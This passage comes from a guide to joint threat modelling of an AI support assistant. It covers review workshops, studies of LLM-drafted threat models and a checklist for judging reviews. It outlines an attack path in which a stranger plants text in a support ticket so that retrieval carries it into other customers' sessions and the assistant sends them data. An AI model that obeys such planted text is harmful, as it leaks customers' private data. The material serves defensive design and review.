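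| Time | One afternoon | Four to six weeks, mostly testing |
| Who attends | One engineer each from chat, search, identity and email, someone from customer support, and a chairperson | The same people, with the refund and data protection staff, the product manager and a tester who built none of the controls |
| Work | List sources, stores, tools and exits, then trace the worst harm backwards | Trace every harm, rank the paths, choose controls and test them |
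| Result | A marked-up diagram, one or two paths, and a list of unknowns with names beside them | The full graph, ranked paths, evidence matrix and argument for launch |
| When to use it | An early design, or a change that adds something to the diagram | Before launch, if the system handles money or private data |

Organisers can easily forget to invite someone from customer support, who knows what strangers put in tickets and may also know that staff paste supplier emails into them.

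For the workshop, Schneider writes each attack as a story with a person, a goal and a consequence. A story for path B might be, "As a stranger who emails support, I want my ticket to appear in other customers' sessions, so that the assistant sends me their data." He thinks a story that nobody can attach a person to is usually just a worry. That rule would exclude path D, where the customer wants nothing improper, so the group should also write one story about an accident. He also advises against proposing controls before the group understands the whole path. Engineers find this hard, and an early argument about filters can take up the afternoon.

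A short review that traces only stolen data should find path B and the stranger's order number. It will probably miss path C, which ends in a refund. The reviewers should therefore list in their results the harms they did not trace.

### Drafting the threat model with a language model

A language model can produce a first draft from a diagram, a description of the system and a list of threats such as STRIDE. GitLab has made this its standard way to begin. Its Threat Model Agent combines STRIDE with PASTA, a method that works from business goals to simulated attacks, and the work proceeds in stages:

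1. An engineer describes the feature, and the agent asks questions about it.
2. The agent drafts a data-flow diagram, a table of threats and a classification of the data. The engineer confirms each threat before it goes in.
3. The agent can score the draft against a checklist of 22 points and list the gaps.
4. The feature's own team compares the draft with how the feature really works, deletes false threats and adds missing ones.
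5. The application security team reviews the finished document.

GitLab tells staff to use at least Claude Opus 5 because smaller models cover threats noticeably less well, though it publishes no measurements to support this. The fourth stage is the delicate one in a joint review, because a team that knows one feature can correct the draft for that feature, but path B needs corrections from five teams.

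Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, measured what such tools miss. They took two practice applications with 70 deliberate flaws between them and gave two tools the diagrams and descriptions, but not the list of flaws. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one proposed threat described it or the condition behind it:

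$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{known flaws covered}}{\text{all known flaws}}$$

ThreMoLIA, the researchers' own tool, used GPT-5 and covered 65 of the 70 flaws, or 93%. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed STRIDE rules, covered 39, or 56%, and missed all ten flaws in a bank's AI support assistant. Giving ThreMoLIA more documents didn't always help. On the bank application, it covered 46 of 63 flaws from the basic description, 54 with some project documents and 52 with more. Merging the last two runs raised coverage to 58, the figure used in the total.

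The measure favours a tool that proposes many threats, because it doesn't penalise false ones. Adamov and colleagues left false threats out, reasoning that a valid threat needn't match a flaw in the application. GPT-5 may also have seen these public applications in training, although the team renamed them.

Other studies of LLM-based threat modelling are less favourable. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 generated threat models with the work of novices and experts. The tools did poorly overall and worst on the threats that experts found. In tests at Carleton University on 5G networks, no model exceeded 72% accuracy. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised fewer false threats but missed more real ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reverse. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested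 models on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models sped up the work and proposed some plausible threats missing from the list, but lacked the experts' depth. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models. The larger models were generally better, but still not reliable enough.

Most of these models are now old, and current ones would probably miss less. But if no document mentions that staff paste supplier emails into tickets, a better model won't have that information either. It may also invent attack steps. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes a tool that generates attack trees, acknowledges this problem in the tool's output. The reviewer can check for invented steps by asking which arrow on the diagram each step uses.

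The evidence has a larger gap for joint reviews, because these studies scored individual threats and not whole paths. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites a test on power-grid equipment in which STRIDE worked well for single components but could miss threats that arise between them. A model that fills in a STRIDE table component by component may miss the same kind of threat, only faster. The reviewer can instead give the model the finished graph, ask where else each piece of stored text could go, and have the team that owns the store check every arrow the model adds.

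### Telling a joint review from three documents stapled together

Someone who has to judge a finished review can check most of the following in an hour, without repeating the work.

- The review has one diagram, and at least one path on it crosses chat, retrieval and tools. Schneider calls a diagram without boundaries between such zones "a component diagram with optimism".
- Each store has the same name throughout. If the search chapter has a "ticket index" and the tool chapter a "CRM feed", the writers may not have noticed that they meant the same text.
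- Each path has one owner, who can explain every link, including those that other teams run.
- An assumption in one part has an answer in another. If the email rule relies on the customer's address on file, the identity team should have said who can change that address.
- At least one test starts in one session and ends in another.
- The review includes a harm without an attacker, such as path D.
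- It records the routes that the team dropped, with reasons, and the questions that suppliers didn't answer.

Schneider's talk includes a longer checklist for the points where data passes from one zone to another. Its questions include whether stored memory carries a record of its source and whether unchecked tool output can enter memory. Under the checklist's instructions, any answer other than "yes" counts as a gap, but for the second question "yes" is the dangerous answer. A reviewer should ask for the reason behind each answer instead of counting the "yes" answers.

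A team can write a document that passes all these checks, so it is worth talking to its members as well. The reviewer can pick a real support ticket and ask an engineer from the search team where its text could end up. An engineer who took part in a joint review should be able to trace the text to the email tool and name the rule that stops it there.
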